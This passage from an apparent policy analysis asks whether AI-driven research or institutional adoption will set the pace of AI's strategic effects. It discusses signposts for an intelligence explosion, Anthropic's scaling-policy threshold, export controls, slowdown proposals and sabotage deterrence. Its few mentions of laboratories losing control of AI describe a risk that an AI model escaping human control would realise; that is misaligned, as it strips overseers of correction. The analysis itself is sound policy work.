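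Smith and colleagues plan future runs of Robot Insurgency in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly or may start with better-protected infrastructure. Comparing these runs with the originals could show how players think earlier adoption would change the crisis. Adding a third turn, set two years later, would make players deal with the effects of the measures they had ordered.

Scenario writers can vary the pace without running a wargame. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* presents five scenarios ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, whereas RAND's eight futures vary who develops AGI and whom it strengthens. Both sets help planners look for policies that work in several futures. Isolating what drives the pace would require pairs of scenarios that differ only in the speed of research or only in the speed of adoption.

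The main practical obstacle is the number of games. Forty afternoons with senior officials would be hard to arrange, but AI models could play many of the preliminary rounds. In *AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek each play their own developer in a race to AGI, with one turn per year. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025) describes a similar tool that In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with the CIA, developed to play open-ended war games with or against people. Researchers could run the same race hundreds of times with turns of a month, a quarter and a year, and see whether the winner changes. But these runs would not provide hundreds of independent judgements, because the same few models would play in all of them, and their internet training data probably includes *AI 2027*.

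## Observations that would tell the two accounts apart

Wargames can show how leaders might respond to fast or slow AI progress, but governments have to watch real laboratories, armies and factories to find out which is happening. A signpost is an observation, chosen in advance, that is more likely under one account of the future than another. Choosing it in advance matters because people can fit almost any news to either account afterwards. When a new model disappoints, for example, one side sees a bottleneck and the other a brief pause.

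### How far one observation should move an opinion

Suppose an official thinks an intelligence explosion and slow, adoption-led change are equally likely, and assumes for now that only one of them can happen. The official decides to watch whether AI makes progress at the leading laboratory five times as fast by the end of 2028. The official gives this a 60 per cent chance if an explosion is coming and a 20 per cent chance if not. The observation is three times as likely under an explosion, so seeing it multiplies the odds by three:

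$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.6}{0.2} = 3$$

Odds of three to one are a probability of 75 per cent. A colleague who started at 20 per cent would end at 43 per cent, so the two would still disagree. If the date passes and progress has not become five times as fast, the official should drop from 50 to 33 per cent, because that outcome was twice as likely without an explosion as with one.

A second signpost of the same strength would raise the official's confidence from 75 to 90 per cent, but only if it were independent of the first. Benchmark scores and staff surveys from one company in the same month are not independent. Measurement errors also weaken the evidence. If the official's figures were wrong one time in five, a single positive reading would justify only 64 per cent confidence instead of 75.

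Some striking figures barely help to tell the two accounts apart. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. But people who expect slow adoption could have predicted this too, since programmers can specify their tasks clearly and check the results quickly. If the chance of such a rise was 95 per cent on one account and 80 per cent on the other, seeing it would raise the probability of the first account from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent.

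### Indicators already on offer

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report a standard set of figures. Some, such as how much chips, data and long training runs limit research, would help estimate how likely an explosion is. Companies would also report how they divide research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers. Economists need this breakdown to improve their estimates of $r$, the returns to research effort.

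Other figures would help detect an explosion as it began, including the share of research contributions made by AI and how fast algorithms become more efficient. The rest of the list concerns human control, such as how a company decides to use a new model more widely in its own research. Chan and colleagues set no thresholds for the items on the list, and they admit that defining an explosion precisely is "tricky".

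*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same lead author, recommends that companies track how many researchers they employ, how they use their computing power and what share of their research spending goes to capital instead of people. These figures are fairly easy to collect, while randomised comparisons of people and AI would take much more work. The paper advises using several figures together because each can change for reasons other than automation. The capital share, for example, can rise simply because chips become more expensive.

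Anthropic and others already publish figures of this kind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the companies have not proposed values that would trigger limits. Without them, a company can report rising automation every quarter and nobody has to decide whether it has risen too far.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a September 2025 meeting of about 80 people, including two members of Congress, at the United States Capitol. Participants thought existing benchmarks measured strategic risk poorly. The Federation afterwards suggested watching for AI that can automate research, work alone for long periods or contribute meaningfully to military decisions.

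These suggestions would need numbers and dates before anyone could test them. They also mix the two accounts. One speaker defined AGI as a system that could "automate the process of automation", which puts research first. Another described "deception machines" that would leave governments in a permanent fog of war, which depends on somebody using them. Participants also wanted to monitor signs of bioweapons activity. Those signs could warn of a serious danger but would reveal little about what sets the pace, because a weak model that had spread widely could cause the same harm as a much more capable new one.

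### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated AI research. One is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

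The second test requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give

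$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

so progress has doubled if the company achieves an 81-fold gain in a single year. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in that year instead of three times.

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic added a warning to the risk factors in the prospectus for its planned share sale. It said that internal estimates and expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The warning does not say that Anthropic has met the definition.

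Three days later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Cotra argued the next day that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the doubling threshold. Cotra compared the policy's wording with METR's findings that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast. The policy requires only that AI's role be plausible, so the part of the argument about AI's role is strong. However, Cotra had not seen the unredacted assessment.

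The first half depends on the baseline. METR's main estimate of 1.9 compares recent progress with an earlier period that included a slow stretch, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress. If that progress had been 20 per cent faster than METR's baseline, the estimate would fall to about 1.6. But Anthropic can also meet the definition if it expects its next models to bring a doubling, even if it hasn't observed one yet. Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the public figures are too close to the threshold to confirm it.

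Anthropic can also change the threshold. Its record of changes describes an earlier version of the policy with separate thresholds for automating entry-level research and for dramatically accelerating "effective scaling". It issued five versions between February and July 2026. Outsiders can apply a consistent standard by testing later claims against the July wording.

### Ten signposts

Even an undisputed doubling of the pace would not tell the two accounts apart, because Davidson expects full automation to double or triple it without an intelligence explosion. The first threshold in the table is therefore a fivefold speed-up. All the thresholds are illustrative, and passing one by the end of 2028 would count in favour of the research-driven account.

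| Signpost | If research sets the pace | If adoption sets the pace | Threshold by the end of 2028 | Data source | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress multiplier attributable to AI | Keeps rising | Levels off at 2 or 3 | 5, for six months | Evaluators with internal company data | Extra chips, or a slow baseline |
| Progress with compute held flat | Software efficiency doubles faster each time | Each doubling takes longer | Three doublings in a row, each faster than the last | Trials on a fixed stock of chips | Algorithms that pay off only at large scale |
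| Research work AI does with only high-level supervision | Approaches all of it | Stalls at work nobody can specify | 95 per cent | Company logs | Looser supervision, or a new definition of "work" |
| Gap between internal and released models | Widens | Stays small, because companies need customers | Two years of progress at the 2025 pace | Auditors who can test unreleased models | Safety or legal delays |
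| Share of compute spent on internal research | Rises | Falls as customers use more | 1.5 times the 2026 share | Audited company figures | Weak sales |
| Time from model release to use on classified networks | Falls to days, even for risky uses | Stays at months or years for risky uses | 30 days for software that helps to choose targets | Defence ministries and suppliers | An order to skip testing |
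| Funded military programmes | Emergency money arrives within months | New programmes wait for the budget | Most new AI programmes funded within six months of a request | Budget documents and government auditors | Secret budgets, or old programmes relabelled as AI |
| Firm-level productivity | Changes little, then jumps | Rises slowly, most in reorganised firms | AI adds 3 percentage points a year | Business surveys and company accounts | Recessions and booms |
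| Gain from a better model when nothing else changes | Large | Small until the organisation changes | Output per worker up by half | Trials in matched offices or military units | Staff who change their habits unprompted |
| Factory and robot output | Doubles in about a year | Grows over many years | Yearly robot installations double | International Federation of Robotics | Subsidies, and robots without AI |

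Progress with compute held flat would be the most informative thing to observe, because it tests the feedback loop directly. Chan and colleagues cite a definition of "self-sustaining acceleration" in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They consider it a necessary condition for a software-driven explosion. But the acceleration could be hard to see. With $r$ at 1.2, full automation and no losses from duplicated work, each doubling would take about 11 per cent less time than the last. If the first took four and a half months, the second would take only about two weeks less.

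Auditors should measure the gap between a laboratory's internal and released models by what the models can do, because that gap can grow even when the release delay stays the same. If a laboratory always releases models three months after finishing them and research becomes ten times as fast, those three months contain two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

The share of compute that goes to research can mislead for a similar reason. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If a company's total computing power triples while research's share falls from 50 to 40 per cent, research still has 2.4 times as much as before, so auditors need the totals as well as the shares.

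Capability measurements are becoming less reliable. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. This is a reason to prefer signposts based on what organisations do with AI, such as the test of a better model with nothing else changed. That test could also support the adoption-driven account. If two army units receive the same new model and only the one that has reorganised plans its deliveries better, adoption made the difference.

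### When both processes run at once

Both accounts can be true, because research can accelerate while adoption stays slow. The official's calculation left out this possibility. It is safer to ask separately whether research is accelerating itself and whether the effects outside the laboratory have to wait for adoption.

Suppose the official gives a 25 per cent chance to each of the four combinations of fast or slow research with fast or slow adoption. Progress at the leading laboratory then becomes five times as fast, which is three times as likely if research is fast than if it is slow, whether adoption is fast or slow. The chance of fast research rises to 75 per cent, while the chance of slow adoption stays at 50 per cent. The evidence therefore falls far short of showing that the adoption-driven account has failed.

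The answer can also differ between kinds of events. If research sets the pace of cyber attacks and adoption sets the pace of army logistics, a single answer will be wrong about one of them.

### The best evidence is secret

Most of the research signposts depend on data that only AI companies have, because the companies use new models internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting laws either don't cover internal use adequately or don't specify which figures companies must report.

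Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a public version can leave out. According to Brinsa, the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it appeared to rule out a factor of two when the question was still open.

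A company's decision not to publish its figures can also be weak evidence of an explosion. If a company would withhold them 80 per cent of the time during an explosion and 40 per cent otherwise, a missing report raises the probability of an explosion from 50 to 67 per cent. The real shift should be smaller, because companies also have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. METR at least had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, so readers know where the gaps are.

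Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals protect trade secrets, but they could hide a speed-up at a single company. If one company's progress becomes five times as fast while four others stay at their old pace, the average is only 1.8 times the old pace. A regulator would also need the highest figure, even if it kept the company's name secret.

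### Adoption figures arrive late

*AI 2027* simulates nine months between a superhuman coder and superintelligence. If those months began in January 2028, the robot count for that year would not appear until 2029, and it would mostly describe machines that factories had ordered before the breakthrough. The Census Bureau's survey of firms, run every two weeks, would give results much sooner, but they would hardly reflect a change inside one laboratory.

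A jump in such figures is strong evidence of an explosion, but the lack of a jump is almost no evidence against one. Suppose robot installations have a 5 per cent chance of doubling within a year by the end of 2028 if an explosion is under way, and a 1 per cent chance otherwise. A doubling would raise the probability of an explosion from 50 to 83 per cent, while no doubling would lower it only to 49 per cent. A government could therefore learn almost nothing about the laboratories from years of flat robot figures.

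A government that waits for fully automated research before acting could also act too late. In May 2026 METR criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Anthropic's probable doubling by October came while people still did some of the most important parts of the work.

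## Protecting a lead or speeding adoption

Governments have to set budgets and export rules before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion or institutional adoption will set the pace. A government that expects an intelligence explosion to turn a lead of months into one of years tries to keep advanced chips away from rivals, concentrate computing power in its best labs and guard model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. If adoption sets the pace, a government does better to train engineers, shorten procurement and help ordinary firms install AI.

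### Two programmes

Aschenbrenner, who expects an explosion, called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electricity to beat China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in 2024 that a group of allied countries build AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they would need to keep up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the first broad American controls on chip sales to China, in October 2022, partly to a belief among some of the officials behind them that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently.

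RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that the United States is training for a sprint to AGI when it should prepare for a marathon of diffusion. Most of the paper lays out a national strategy for diffusion. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) uses the same metaphor and recommends changing education and workforce training, modernizing institutions, and developing a national vision that the public helps shape.

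Kahl and Mitre want tax credits and grants to bring AI and robots into manufacturing, logistics and energy, with retraining and stronger unemployment benefits for workers who lose their jobs. They also want government-backed finance for digital infrastructure in poorer countries, where China offers subsidised systems that are "good enough". They would also enforce chip controls and tighten security at laboratories, so a government can combine measures that speed adoption with measures that protect a lead.

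Most adoption measures take years to work. A student who starts a four-year engineering degree in 2027 graduates in 2031, more than three years after superintelligence arrives in *AI 2027*. Chip controls work sooner, but they don't help an army use the models it already has.

### American policy at the end of 2026

The US government currently pursues both aims. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted the spread of AI by requiring licences for advanced chips across much of the world and controlling the export of some model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Several administration officials doubted that AGI was near, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". The administration's AI Action Plan that year aimed to remove regulations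 and speed up data-centre construction and government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened chip controls again. The controls had long restricted sales to China, but according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, they did not clearly stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips through the cloud. To close that gap, the new rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

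Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as a "total processing performance" of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

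Frontier laboratories train on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule applies far below that scale. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. It formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Dropping the weights control looks odd if research decides the contest, since a rival that copied a model could quickly erase a lead. The change may matter little in practice, because laboratories have commercial reasons not to export their best weights and licensing requirements don't stop theft.

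The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also commits the United States to promoting "the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate business. The "super intelligence" chips it covers are the ones companies use for ordinary AI.

### Where the programmes conflict

Sacks has argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to build its own. But selling chips to China would be risky even if adoption sets the pace, because hospitals, factories and armies need chips to run AI every day. Sales would therefore speed up China's adoption as well as its research. The case for selling is much stronger in third countries, where an American refusal could hand the market to Chinese suppliers. The November rule is a compromise that restricts sales to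 five more countries but exempts many sales to American-owned companies there. A Brazilian firm could then rent chips from an American cloud provider, though a Brazilian provider would find it harder to buy them.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, sharpen the conflict between protecting a lead and speeding adoption. They help small firms and military units adopt AI cheaply, but they also give rivals the results of expensive research, and nobody can recall them once they are released. One possible compromise is to release models a year late. At the pace METR measured, the newest models could by then handle tasks about ten times as long as the open models could. The delay would protect much of the lead but leave users of open models with much weaker tools.

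Wide use of a model need not conflict with secrecy, because customers can use it over the internet without holding its weights. The two do conflict when an army wants the model on its own isolated network or an ally wants it in a data centre in its own country, since each installation puts another copy of the weights where a spy might reach it.

Money and chips are also limited. A chip running experiments can't serve a hospital at the same time, so concentrating compute on research can directly slow adoption. Conversely, Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on compute for capabilities research could leave more compute for customers.

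### Measures that help either way

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six possible American strategies and identifies "no-regret" steps that could begin any of them. Better security at laboratories could plausibly be such a step. It protects a research lead from theft, and armies and banks need to know that nobody has tampered with the models they use. More electricity also helps both laboratories and their customers.

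Independent testing also has two uses. People who fear an explosion want it because a model might be dangerous. It could also build public trust, which Klaassen and McDonald expect to decide how widely a country can use AI. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that if AI accidents become routine, a country that recovers from them slightly better could build up a decisive advantage over time.

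Kahl and Mitre also suggest sharing information about AI incidents with China, and the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting them. A hotline costs little, whichever account is right. It is harder to agree on measures that use scarce money or chips, and listing no-regret steps doesn't resolve how to divide those resources.

### Why expecting an explosion can mean slowing down

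The AI Futures Project takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion more seriously than almost anyone, but its plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, make laboratories more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. That is nearly the opposite of concentrating compute in one national champion.

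Amodei also wants to slow down, but by much less. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should improve slowly enough for work on preventing harm to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. It outlines a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and admit independent evaluators. The law would also impose a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model could help develop its successors.

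Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Six weeks may be a lot for a company to give up, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The team thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working during those weeks with the help of its existing models. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each improved model in turn, delaying its use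 in research.

| Measure | Median delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The medians also come from wide distributions, and the team had not anticipated how much AI would speed up Anthropic's research by the autumn. Still, the contrast between a single late training run and a repeated wait doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

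Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and wants talks with China while export controls stay in place. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American laboratories resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing.

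A lead is still useful under either plan, because a country can use the extra time to proceed more carefully. Chip controls and laboratory security can therefore appeal to people who oppose racing to AGI.

An agreement to slow research could also let adoption continue largely unaffected. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. The two governments don't trust each other, so the proposal depends heavily on verification. Checking large training runs should be easier than checking software research, because big data centres are harder to hide than better algorithms.

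### Threatening sabotage or riding out the danger

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect fear of sabotage to restrain the race. They argue that if a state tries to dominate the world through AI, it can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first with cyber attacks and later perhaps with strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to attack. They think the leading AI powers are already deterred from seeking dominance in this way.

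The threat of attack makes most sense if research sets the pace and takes place in a few large buildings. Even then, a rival has to notice the project in time. A software-driven intelligence explosion might show few outward signs, so the rival could strike too late or attack over a false alarm. If adoption sets the pace, a state has no comparable target, because its opponent's strength is spread across thousands of offices, factories and military units.

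Threats of sabotage may also leave both sides worse off. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", pre-emptive strikes or repeated rounds makes the contest less stable, although repetition often helps players cooperate in the textbook prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when the two countries face growing shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control.

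In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base their whole strategy on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, and they think it makes sense whatever path leads to AGI.

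The name comes from nuclear strategy, in which a country that can survive a first strike, for instance by keeping missiles on submarines, has less reason to fire in a panic. The analogy is weaker for AI because nobody yet knows which weapons the defences would have to stop. The Pentagon would also have to fund, test and approve those defences. A strategy meant to work whichever account is right therefore depends on fast adoption if research suddenly accelerates.

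### A table of losses

A simple table can help a government choose between the programmes while it is unsure what sets the pace. Suppose officials score each outcome from 0 (no loss) to 100 (catastrophe). The scores here are invented.

| Policy | If research sets the pace | If adoption sets the pace | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect a lead | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Speed adoption | 80 | 10 | 80 |

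Protecting a lead limits the worst loss to 50, so a government that cares only about the worst case would choose it. The choice would change if chip controls alienated enough allies to raise that loss to 90, because speeding adoption would then have the smaller worst loss.

A government that has some idea of the odds can compare average losses instead. If $p$ is the probability that research sets the pace, these are

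$$\text{Protect a lead: } 20p + 50(1-p) = 50 - 30p$$

$$\text{Speed adoption: } 80p + 10(1-p) = 10 + 70p$$

The two policies have the same expected score when $p$ is 0.4. Speeding adoption scores higher when $p$ is 0.2, by 44 to 24, and protecting a lead scores higher when $p$ is 0.5, by 45 to 35. Two officials who accept the same scores can therefore recommend opposite policies if one puts $p$ at 0.3 and the other at 0.5.

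Splitting the effort does better in the worst case than committing fully to either goal. If benefits rise in proportion to spending, putting 70 per cent into protecting a lead and 30 per cent into adoption gives a loss of 38, whether an intelligence explosion or institutional adoption sets the pace. The calculation works for budgets but not for some of the hardest decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights, because they can't be split.

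A more serious objection is that the table treats the danger as a fact about the world that policy can't change. Racing might itself cause a disaster, because a laboratory skips safety tests or a frightened rival attacks its data centres. Suppose protecting a lead turns into a race, which adds a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe if research sets the pace. The score of 20 then becomes

$$0.7 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 100 = 44$$

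and protecting a lead is the better choice only if $p$ is above about 53 per cent. At even odds the recommendation flips, with an average loss of 47 for protecting a lead and 45 for speeding adoption. A worst-case rule no longer helps much, since a foreign laboratory could also lose control of its AI while the home government was busy training engineers.

The policy can change the probability. A government that moves money and chips from adoption into research makes an explosion more likely, and its rivals may copy it. Suppose the chance that research sets the pace is 60 per cent if the government races and 30 per cent if it speeds adoption. With the new score of 44, the average loss is about 46 for racing but only 31 for speeding adoption. The table has no row for a country that protects its lead and uses it to slow down, as Amodei wants, or for an international agreement like the one Lifland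 prefers.

Transformer warns that the American narrative of a race to AGI could become self-fulfilling. China's AI Plus plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, though the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. The Trump administration published its Action Plan during an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The plan's opening line declares a race for "global dominance", and one Chinese attendee said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.
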